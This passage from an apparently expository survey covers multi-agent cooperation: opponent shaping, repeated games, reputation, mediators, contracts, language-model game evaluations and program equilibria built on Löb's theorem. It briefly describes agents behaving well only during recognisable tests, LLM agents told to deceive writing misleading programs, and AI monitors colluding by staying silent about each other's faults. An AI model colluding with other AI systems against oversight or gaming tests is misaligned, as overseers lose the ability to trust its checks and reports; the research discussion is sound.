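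Learning to shape also takes a lot of practice. To learn to cooperate with copies of themselves in the Prisoner's Dilemma, M-FOS trained on about 2.8 million co-player lifetimes, each containing many matches and updates, and a version of DUOS trained on 256,000. Weis and colleagues collected 600,000 games of 100 rounds for each run of their main method, after 200,000 games for pretraining. No agent could practise on a real competitor that often, so it has to train on simulated co-players. Its success then depends on how closely they resemble the real competitor.

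Most of the evidence comes from games with two moves per round, and the results don't always carry over to larger games. In the Coin Game, DUOS learned a rule that was almost the same as ordinary reinforcement learning and didn't shape the other agent's learning at all, probably because the researchers gave the rule too few ways to change the update there. Before entering earlier methods in the tournament, Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce their published results. LOQA and Advantage Alignment didn't pass this check, so the tournament has no results for either.

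*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a version of Advantage Alignment for several players, which replaces the co-player's advantage with the sum of all the co-players' advantages. The agent's own past advantages are still added into one total, so the term doesn't distinguish the co-player that caused a loss from the others. If one member of a group cheats, the agent learns to withhold help from everyone.

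Advantage Alignment can still work in a group. Duque and colleagues tested it in a game where seven players pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Five copies of the trained agent played with two greedy agents. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and no other method scored above 0.94. The 1.63 came from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may have done worse.

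### Guarantees and motives

None of the trained shapers has a worst-case guarantee like that of the 5/7 extortion rule. Foerster and colleagues warned that an adversary might exploit LOLA by searching more widely than LOLA's small steps allow. Piche and colleagues tested their agents against greedy and learning opponents but did not bound what a different opponent could do.

Training the DUOS rule against exploiters makes it somewhat harder to exploit. Lee and colleagues repeatedly froze the rule, trained a new opponent to beat it and added that opponent to the training pool. In matching pennies, this cut the rule's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144, compared with 0 for a coin toss.

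Whether shaping helps or harms the co-player depends partly on what the shaper wants. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed only the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the co-player's average score rose from 0.10 to 2.86. It also depends on whether the co-player can resist. DUOS exploited naive learners, but two copies of it cooperated with each other in 93.4% of rounds. Even the cooperative agents that Piche and colleagues trained exploited a partner that always made the fair proposal in the game of dividing items, averaging 134 points a round to the partner's 103.

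## Cooperation through repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

The agents in the last section learned to cooperate because of how their designers trained them. Someone who controls the rules of an encounter can instead change the game so that even an agent that cares only about its own score has reason to cooperate. They can do this by repeating the game, keeping public records of past behavior, adding a third party that acts for the players, or making payments enforceable.

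### The folk theorem

Against grim trigger at a continuation probability of 0.8, steady cooperation earned 10 points and immediate defection 7. For any continuation probability δ, the totals are 2/(1 − δ) for cooperation and 3 + δ/(1 − δ) for defection. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. Two grim-trigger players are in equilibrium whenever their match lasts two rounds or more on average.

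The folk theorem extends this to other games and other outcomes. In the version that Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) give in *Test-then-Punish*, the players pick one equilibrium of the single-round game as the punishment, and any outcome that gives each of them at least as much. They play that outcome until someone deviates, and then play the punishment forever. This is an equilibrium if, for every player,

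δ ≥ (highest possible payoff − agreed payoff) / (highest possible payoff − punishment payoff).

The equilibrium is also *subgame perfect*, meaning that no player gains by deviating at any point, even after someone else has deviated. The threat of punishment is credible because each player's best response during the punishment is to carry it out.

The theorem doesn't determine which outcome the players will reach. Suppose that δ is 0.8 and that two players cooperate for three rounds, but in every fourth round one defects while the other still cooperates. Any departure from this pattern triggers permanent defection. The favoured player expects 10.9 points in total and the other expects 8.3, compared with 10 each from steady cooperation. The second player still does best to follow the pattern, because even in a fourth round cooperating is worth 6.6 points from then on, while defecting is worth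 5. This pattern is therefore an equilibrium, as are steady cooperation and permanent defection.

### Punishing on statistical evidence

Grim trigger works only if each player can see whether the other kept to the agreement. Suppose both intend to cooperate but each defects by mistake in 5% of rounds. At least one of them then defects in almost 10% of rounds, so grim trigger ends cooperation after about ten rounds on average. Players face the same difficulty whenever an agreement calls for random play, because they can't tell from a single move which probabilities produced it.

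Capitaine and colleagues have the players punish only when a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that everyone is complying. They compare this to financial auditing and to anti-doping programmes, which track an athlete's biological markers over time and impose sanctions when natural variation is unlikely to explain the results.

One version of the test keeps a running score for each player, starting at 1. After each move, it multiplies the player's score by an estimate of how likely that move was, based on the player's earlier moves, and divides by the probability the agreement assigns to the move. If a player complies, the probability that their score ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the match lasts. The test therefore remains valid when players check it after every round, like the confidence sequences that Li and Huang used in poker. To keep the total chance of a false alarm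 below 5% with two players, the players punish when either score reaches 40.

Suppose the agreement is to cooperate 95% of the time, and a player is punished once its score passes 40. A player that defects in the first two rounds reaches a score of 133 and is punished. A player that first cooperates for 20 rounds lowers its score to 0.13 and can then defect six times in a row before a seventh defection triggers punishment. Because a player with a good record can cheat without being punished, the strategy isn't subgame perfect. Capitaine and colleagues prove only that it is an approximate Nash equilibrium against players that deviate by using the same mix of cooperation and defection probabilities in every round.

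Slow detection also requires players to be more patient. If a player cooperates 85% of the time instead of 95%, the test would typically need about 90 rounds to detect the change. But the proven upper bound is more than 3,000 rounds, and with a delay that long the theorem applies only to matches that last over 5,000 rounds on average.

The other version of the test divides the match into blocks, compares each player's moves in a block with the agreed frequencies, and then starts again with the next block. Past good behaviour can't offset later deviations, so this version works against every kind of deviation and is approximately subgame perfect, except after rare histories. But any fixed chance of a false alarm per block makes wrongful punishment certain over an endless match. With a 1% chance per block, the chance of at least one false alarm within 100 blocks is 63%.

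Longer blocks reduce false alarms but give a cheater more time before the next check. For two players with two actions each and payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the paper's settings guarantee an equilibrium to within 0.1 only when blocks last about 1.1 million rounds. The results show that players can base punishment on statistical evidence, but no real negotiation lasts that many rounds.

### Reputation

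When agents change partners every round, a victim may never get to retaliate, but later partners can if they see the defector's record. If they all retaliate, agent A gets 3 points for defecting against B and 1 point in each later round, the same as against grim trigger, so the threshold is again 1/2.

This only works if others are willing to punish A. Suppose C meets A, expects A to defect, and δ is 0.8. If records show only what each agent did, C's retaliation will look like any other defection, and C's later partners will punish it too. C would then get 1 point now and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 5. By cooperating, C would get 0 now but keep its good reputation and get 2 in every later round, for a discounted total of 8. C therefore cooperates, so the threat to punish A is not credible.

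If the records also show that A had defected before C retaliated, later partners can excuse C, who now gets 9 points by punishing. The *standing* strategy applies this rule. Every agent starts as "good" and becomes "bad" only by defecting against a good partner. An agent using the strategy cooperates with good partners and defects against bad ones.

Reputation therefore needs accurate records that reach an agent's next partner, with enough history to distinguish an agent that defected to punish cheating from one that cheated. It also needs stable identities, since an agent that can return under a new name can escape a bad record.

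### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of any agent that delegates its move. It publishes its rule in advance and can see who has delegated. Suppose that it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player that delegates alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma then has a third option:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects | Co-player delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
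| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Agent delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it earns one point more when the co-player also delegates. Two selfish agents can therefore cooperate in a single round, without past or future interactions. This would fail if the mediator also cooperated for a player that delegated alone, because the other player could then defect and earn 3.

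The players must trust the mediator to follow its published rule, and it must have the authority to act for them.

### Contracts

A contract changes the payoffs by moving points between the players. Suppose both sign an agreement under which anyone who cooperates receives 2 points from the other:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Agent defects | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

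Cooperation now earns 1 point more than defection whatever the co-player does. When both cooperate, the payments cancel out. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperation earn more than defection.

Contracts require an authority that can enforce payments and something of value to transfer. Tewolde and colleagues point out that giving away an object with sentimental value may hurt the giver more than it benefits the receiver. Both players also have to agree to the contract. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that players still don't reach cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when each can only bind itself to payments unilaterally.

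Non-binding talk, a public commitment by one player to a fixed move, and recommendations from a shared signal all leave defection as the best choice in the single-round dilemma. Commitments that depend on the other player's commitment can solve the dilemma, for instance when the players are programs that read each other's code.

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem about all four mechanisms. It applies to any game with a Nash equilibrium and some other combination of actions that every player prefers to it. Mediators and contracts each make the better payoffs achievable in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition does too if the continuation probability is high enough, as does reputation with full records of partners' past partners. If records show only an agent's own encounters, the result holds only for Nash equilibrium, which doesn't require threats to be credible. The original equilibrium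 also remains under every mechanism. For example, an agent gains nothing by signing a contract if everyone else will reject it and defect.

### How language models use the mechanisms

The theorem treats the four mechanisms as equally capable, so Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to test how well language models use them. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models were told to maximise their own points. In the mediator and contract games, each model proposed a design, the players voted, and they then played under the winning design. Repeated games continued after each round with probability 0.8, and the models saw the three most recent rounds. Every model played every other, making more than 50,000 decisions in total.

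Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models played three other games:

- In the public goods game, each of three players keeps a point or puts it into a pot, which grows by half and is split equally.
- In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each claim an amount from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower claim, but the lower claimant gets 2 more and the higher claimant 2 less, so each wants to undercut the other.
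- In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more with the other, who decides whether to share the returns. If the investor trusts and the other keeps everything, they get 0 and 20.

The table shows average payoffs. The "share of gain" columns are averaged over the four games, on a scale where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Share of gain | Share of gain after selection | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust |
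|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *All defect – all cooperate* | *0–100%* | *0–100%* | *1–2* | *1–1.5* | *2–5* | *4–10* |
| None | 7% | 2% | 1.10 | 1.02 | 2.19 | 4.56 |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% | 1.77 | 1.17 | 3.08 | 9.31 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – | 1.41 | 1.09 | 2.12 | 8.00 |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | – | 1.36 | 1.05 | 2.07 | 6.55 |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% | 1.83 | 1.24 | 4.00 | 8.83 |
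| Contract | 80% | 100% | 1.84 | 1.44 | 4.13 | 8.67 |

With no mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated much. Contracts did best on average and mediators came second. The order depended on the game, though, and repetition did best in the trust game. Mediators did worse than contracts because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even to a well-designed mediator. Once everyone had signed a good contract, the right move was easier to see.

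The models designed these mechanisms fairly well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation the best choice whatever the others did. One good proposal was often enough, because the players could vote for it. Signing a contract could also leave a player worse off. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have got if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between runs. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.64 in the same setting, more than the 1.5 each player gets when everyone cooperates.

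The "after selection" column comes from *replicator dynamics*, a simulation that started with equal numbers of each model and, over 1,000 steps, raised the share of those that scored best. Cooperation nearly disappeared without a mechanism but came close to 100% with repetition, mediators and contracts. Models lost share if they defected when cooperating would have scored higher, or cooperated when defecting would have. Each model's behaviour stayed fixed, so the simulation shows what would happen if users kept switching to whichever model scored higher.

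Repetition lost much of its effect when partners changed. The share of the gain fell from 59% to 32%, and to 23% when the models also saw records of their partners' earlier partners, which in theory make punishment credible. In the first round, before anyone had a record, all models except the two Geminis defected 50% to 100% of the time in the public goods game and the Traveller's Dilemma. Models were also less cooperative toward an agent that had just cooperated than toward one with no history. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average score with simple records was 1.54 at a continuation probability of 0.7 and 1.32 at 0.9, although a longer future should make cooperation more attractive. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that language models handle long histories badly, which would explain why the extra records lowered the gain but not why scores fell at the higher continuation probability.

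### Learning reciprocity through gossip

Agents can make better use of reputation if they are trained to do so. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) study a game in which a donor chooses how much to give a recipient, who gains more than the donor gives up. The recipient then rates the donor, and future donors see the rating. An agent has to learn both how much to give and how to rate others. This is hard because a gift can benefit the donor only through the rating, which affects how strangers treat the donor several rounds later.

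Standard reinforcement learning tries to find this connection by trial and error. Lin and colleagues instead have the agent model how each other agent gives and rates, using only public observations. The agent can then calculate how a small change in its own behaviour would change its ratings, then the gifts it receives, and so its total reward. LOLA, from the last section, similarly calculates how an agent's policy affects a co-player's next update, but Lin and colleagues' agent influences the others' opinions of it, not their learning.

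The agent learned to give to some recipients and not others, and to rate donors accordingly. It reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation, the same as an agent with direct access to the others' policies. Whenever the task called for discrimination, four other learning methods learned policies that responded to everyone the same way. The rest of the population followed fixed rules, including a version of standing. The experiments therefore show that one learner can fit into a community that already uses sensible norms, but not that a population of learners would develop such norms.

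### How much models differ

Cooperation also depends heavily on which model is playing. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models from seven developers across 38 games and 826,990 decisions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored similarly on competitiveness (0.28 to 0.38) and coordination (0.62 to 0.85), but their cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

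A model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its size or reasoning ability, but cooperation could change sharply between generations from the same developer. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Such changes are a problem for reputation systems, because an agent may keep its name and record after its owner replaces the model behind it.

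The models knew these games had ten rounds, so the standard argument predicts defection throughout. GPT-5 Nano came close to that. Gemini 3 Pro began by cooperating 87% of the time, stayed above 54% through round nine and then never cooperated in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when nobody could punish a defection. An opponent that knew this could cooperate for nine rounds and then defect at little risk.

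The last round of a repeated game has the same incentives as a one-shot game, yet CoopEval found almost no one-shot cooperation among recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The studies don't isolate the cause of the difference, because they tested different Claude models with different prompts, and a model in round ten has also seen nine earlier rounds.

The evidence on GPT-5.2 is more consistent. It defected in CoopEval's one-shot games but averaged 1.8 of a possible 2 points in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played the repeated game, most against GPT-5.2 and the rest against each other. With the study's payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0, grim trigger can sustain cooperation if the continuation probability is at least 0.35, and the study used 0.8. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine in ten matches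 and rarely defected first, though it punished defections for longer than people did.

In this experiment, people cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds without chat and in 84% when they could chat once before the match. Chatting before every round added less than one further percentage point. A repeated game has many equilibria, and non-binding talk can help the players settle on a good one, though it can't make cooperation an equilibrium in a one-shot dilemma. People nearly always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish.

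An agent's prompt can affect cooperation as much as its model does. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a resource. When the prompt told two agents to maximise their profit in the current round only, they settled at the Nash equilibrium, where each bids 0.5 and earns 0.5. When it described ten rounds, explained that lower bids would help everyone and suggested punishing exploiters, they moved toward the joint optimum. At bids of 0.1, for example, each would earn 0.9. Because the prompt gave the agents most of this strategy, the experiment is weak evidence that they would have found it alone. With more agents, the hints worked only if each agent could see every other agent's bid. When agents saw only the total, as in a market that publishes only its overall volume, they didn't reach an efficient outcome.

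## Cooperation between agents that can read each other's code

Programs that can read each other's code before they act can cooperate in a single round of play, without repetition, reputation, mediators or contracts. Those all depend on something outside the round, such as a future meeting or an authority that enforces payments.

Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds, each with 10,000 dollars left to spend. Both value a dollar spent on global warming at 2 units, whoever spends it. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units and gets nothing from cleaning the other town's streets. If both spend on global warming, each gets 40,000 units. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000. If only one cleans streets, it gets 50,000 and the other gets 20,000. These are the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0 if we count in tens of thousands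 and subtract 2 from each number. Now suppose that an AI system manages each fund and both funds publish their systems' code because donors demand it.

### Submitting a program instead of a move

In a *program game*, each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input and returns a move. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* in 2004 as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different one. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, but a version of the folk theorem also holds, so many better outcomes are possible in a single round.

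The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

This equilibrium is very brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the original program will defect against a copy of itself that differs only by a comment, a note in the code that doesn't affect what the program does. If two companies wrote the same program independently, their versions would almost certainly differ in some detail and so defect against each other. A designer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but only ones they already knew about.

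### Cooperating only on proof

A more robust program bases its choice on what the other program will do, not on how its code is written. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies one called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs of up to k characters for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

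No opponent can exploit DUPOC if its proof system is *sound* (proves only true statements). DUPOC cooperates only after proving that the opponent will cooperate, so it never cooperates with a defector. The most any program can earn against it is therefore 2 points, so if two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other, they are in equilibrium.

Both copies cooperate if k is large enough, though this isn't obvious. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Such a proof would seem to need another proof inside it, and so on, so one might expect both searches to fail. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the copies would do, about 95% predicted defection.

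The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose a proof system can prove that if a statement P has a proof, then P is true. Löb's theorem is that the system can then prove P itself. Writing □P for "P has a proof" and ⊢ for "the system proves", it becomes:

if ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

Löb's theorem implies that the system can meet this condition, by proving □P → P, only for statements P that it can also prove outright. Every statement with a proof in a sound system is true, but the system can't prove its own soundness in general.

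Let P be the statement that both copies of DUPOC cooperate. If P has a short enough proof, each copy finds it and cooperates, so P is true. The proof system can verify this from the source code, so it proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, it also proves P. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length guarantees that the copies find a short enough proof once k is above some threshold.

The proof of Löb's theorem avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. For DUPOC, it goes roughly like this:

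1. Construct a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ has a proof, then both copies cooperate". A standard result in logic guarantees that such a sentence exists.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Together with Ψ itself, this gives a proof that both copies cooperate.
3. The copies find that proof and cooperate.
4. Steps 2 and 3 have established that if Ψ has a proof, both copies cooperate. This is exactly what Ψ means, so the argument so far is a proof of Ψ. The copies therefore cooperate.

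The same reasoning shows that two copies of CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defect against each other when k is large, because a proof that they defect makes them defect. This happens even though CUPOD seems kinder than DUPOC, since it cooperates by default and never exploits anyone.

### Which programs it cooperates with

Because DUPOC considers only what the other program will do, it can cooperate with programs in other programming languages. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) shows that two copies of FairBot, a version with no limit on proof length, can cooperate even if they use different proof systems, as long as the systems have enough logic in common. DUPOC defects against a program designed to cooperate if that program's code is too tangled for a short proof that it will, so DUPOC rewards designers who write clear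 code.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, so it scores 2 points when it could have scored 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against programs that always cooperate, but cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

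PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system for its second check. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate. Proving that no such proof exists requires proving that FairBot's proof system is consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove anything. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot's second check uses the same system with an added axiom stating that the original system is consistent.

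No program does best against every opponent, since for any program someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program. In games with several good outcomes, the programs would also have to agree on which one to aim for, which is a bargaining problem.

The search is also slow, because the time needed to try every string of characters grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues note that the order of the search doesn't matter, so two copies that tried the known proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. But this works best when designers already know what kind of program theirs will meet.

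### Cooperating by simulation

A program can also predict its opponent by running it, but as in matching pennies, two programs that both do this never reach a move. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld solved this with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, such as 1%, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move.

When two copies play, each program in the chain of simulations has a 1% chance of stopping, so the chain is about 100 programs long on average. The last program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that move, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate.

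The occasional unconditional cooperation makes the program slightly exploitable. Against a constant defector it averages 0.99 points, 0.01 below its security value. The defector averages only 1.02, compared with the 2 it would get by cooperating, so two copies of the program still form an equilibrium. An opponent can't cooperate only in the simulation and defect in the real game, because the simulated program receives the same input as the real one.

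Simulation works on code that is too complicated to prove anything about, but with more than two players it may never finish. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that in a three-player game each program has two others to simulate. If each program has a 1% chance of stopping instead of simulating the others, every simulation starts 1.98 more on average, so the number can grow without end.

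Simulating only one other player, chosen at random, solves this problem but can hide who is to blame for a defection. In their example, players 2 and 3 each choose between giving 3 points to everyone and taking 8 points for themselves. Player 1 can only move 3 points from one of them to the other. If players 2 and 3 both give, everyone gets 6. If player 2 takes instead, it gets 11, and player 1 can only reduce that to 8. Taking becomes unprofitable only if player 3 also stops giving, which leaves player 2 with 5 after player 1's transfer. But if player 1 simulates only player 3 and sees it take, player 1 can't tell whether player 3 is cheating or punishing player 2.

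Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below 0.01. If the count is zero, it moves without simulating anyone. Otherwise it simulates all the players at earlier steps by giving them the same stream with some of its first numbers removed. Each simulated program has a smaller count, so the process always ends. The results form the history of an imaginary repeated game, where player 1 can see who took first. Without a shared source of randomness, programs can still cooperate in this example, but simulation can't produce every equilibrium that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

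### A computer-checked theory

Even small programs of this kind can surprise their designers, and Critch and colleagues left several match-ups unsolved, including DUPOC against CUPOD. They conjectured that DUPOC would defect and CUPOD would cooperate. The two programs are identical except that cooperation and defection are swapped, which suggests that they make opposite moves. But this symmetry might not extend to the proof system, where a statement about cooperation could have a shorter proof than the matching statement about defection.

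In November 2026, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* for a proof system that treats the two actions alike. Its only axiom about the actions is that one of them is the number 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping the actions throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD will cooperate, and CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC will defect. Swapping the actions turns each of these statements into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate with a defector, which is impossible. Both therefore fail, so DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates for every k.

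They also checked the whole theory in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines over about two months. Readers need to trust only the ten definitions the results depend on, an existing logic library and Lean itself, not the agents' proofs.

The work exposed a mistake in an earlier example. Critch and colleagues had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and had expected it to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. But when k is large, it defects against everyone. An "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a proof that the program defects would also prove the quoted statement. The program would find this proof and defect, so by Löb's theorem a proof that it defects exists.

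The researchers determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. The other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within k characters, that another program's search for a proof of up to k characters will fail. Such a proof may need more than k characters. Showing that it fits would settle an open problem in logic about how briefly a proof system can show that none of its own short proofs leads to a contradiction.

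### When a program has only partial information

Real agents rarely see all of each other's code. An agent may be able to query another one without seeing its internals, or may know only which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief, which is a list of possible opponents with a probability for each. A program cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, its *caution*. If that total is 0.7, for example, a program with a caution of 0.6 cooperates and one with a caution of 0.8 defects. DUPOC is no longer safe from exploitation under this rule, because it may cooperate when the real opponent is one it would defect against if it knew.

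Transparency matters only if it reveals what a program will do. Suppose each player can switch to a program that makes any chosen move, without changing the belief about it that the other player's program receives. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the pure equilibria then give the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the ordinary game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect. A test that an agent can recognise has the same weakness, because the agent can behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

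They measured the effect of transparency on eight programs, including DUPOC and CUPOD, in a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual defection 0. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes, from 0 to 1. One kind of information reflected how similarly programs behave, and the other how similar their code is. The researchers also simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

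| Caution | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency rose. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium at full transparency, but none of the 1,000 populations simulated there ended in it.

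These thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about two of the unsettled pairings. If those pairings end in cooperation instead, cooperation is still stable at high transparency, but the more cautious programs can also cooperate in some ranges of low transparency, so there is no longer a single threshold.

### Language models that write and read programs

Until recently, researchers wrote programs for these games by hand. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could read and write such programs. They first showed models 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and 84.2% when the researchers replaced all the names in the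 code with meaningless strings. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

A model that reads code this well can often recognise a cooperative program, but its judgement is not a proof. It could misjudge about one program in eight, and nobody wrote these programs to mislead it. An opponent trying to mislead the model could search for code that it misreads.

In a second experiment, pairs of Kimi K2 agents played a program game with ten stages. In each stage, each agent saw the program the other had written in the previous stage, then wrote its own to play ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game. Some agents were instructed to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped.

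GPT-4o classified the programs, and by its labels the deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to make frequent use of feints, programs written mainly to mislead the opponent. They did not score substantially more than their opponents. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's last program, and lost only a moderate amount to agents that tried to exploit them. In simulated evolution, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while agents that simply maximised their score took over in the Coin Game.

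The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they simplified into variants of tit-for-tat, which depends only on past moves. The cooperation in this experiment is therefore weak evidence that language models can reach a program equilibrium in a single round, where there are no past moves.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write the best response to another agent's policy. They explain that a neural network can't simply take another network's weights as input, because there may be billions of weights and two networks that behave identically can have completely different ones. If two networks read each other's weights, each would also have to grow whenever the other did.

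They therefore wrote policies as ordinary code. A model read one player's program, wrote a program in response, and revised it using error messages and test games. The players then swapped roles. In three simple coordination games, the programs quickly reached the best joint outcome. In a harder game, where two agents had to collect food together, the results were unstable and performance fell in later steps.

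In all of these tests, the two players wanted the same thing. Only the model that wrote the programs read their code, and the finished programs didn't read each other's. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is always the best response to a program that can't react to one's own code, so this method by itself would not produce cooperation there.

### Applying this to real agents

Proofs about an agent's behavior are hardest to find for large neural networks, which most of today's agents are. No general method can prove what an arbitrary program will do. An agent can simulate the other agent instead, but each move could require running it about a hundred times. A language model can judge the code directly, but without the guarantee that a proof gives.

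This kind of cooperation also depends on each player running the program it shows. If an opponent displays DUPOC's code but runs a program that always defects, DUPOC correctly proves that the displayed code would cooperate, so it cooperates and gets 0 while the opponent gets 3. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their model. Agents built on language models would have to exchange their weights, their prompts, and anything else that affects their behaviour. A third party that hosted both agents could confirm what each was running, but the players would have to trust it, as they must trust a mediator.

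Cooperation between agents can also harm others, as when pricing agents collude against customers. Duclaux and colleagues raise the same concern about using one AI system to check another. If two systems would each gain by reporting the other's faults, but both would be better off if neither did, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating means staying silent, and a program like DUPOC would make that silence stable.

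Designers of such checks could limit what the systems know about each other, but in the experiment with eight programs, very little information was sometimes enough for cooperation. At a caution of 0.5, a transparency of 0.07 was enough, which corresponds to about 0.2 of the 3 bits needed to identify the opponent's program.

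## Bargaining under threats

Two programs that read each other's code can reach an outcome that both prefer to conflict, but when there are several such outcomes, reading the code doesn't determine which one they reach. The programs then have to bargain, and either may use threats.

Suppose a rival demands that a company leave a market worth 200 to either of them, and threatens otherwise to spend 100 on negative advertising that would cost the company 500. The company has a reason to comply because the rival would rather not pay for the advertising, and because the harm of 500 is larger than the 200 demanded. The company also has to believe the threat. Leaving the market costs it less on average than refusing if it thinks the chance that the rival will follow through is above 200/500, or 40%. The rival gains 200 if the company leaves and loses 100 if it has to follow through, so the threat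 is profitable on average if the chance that the company leaves is above one third.

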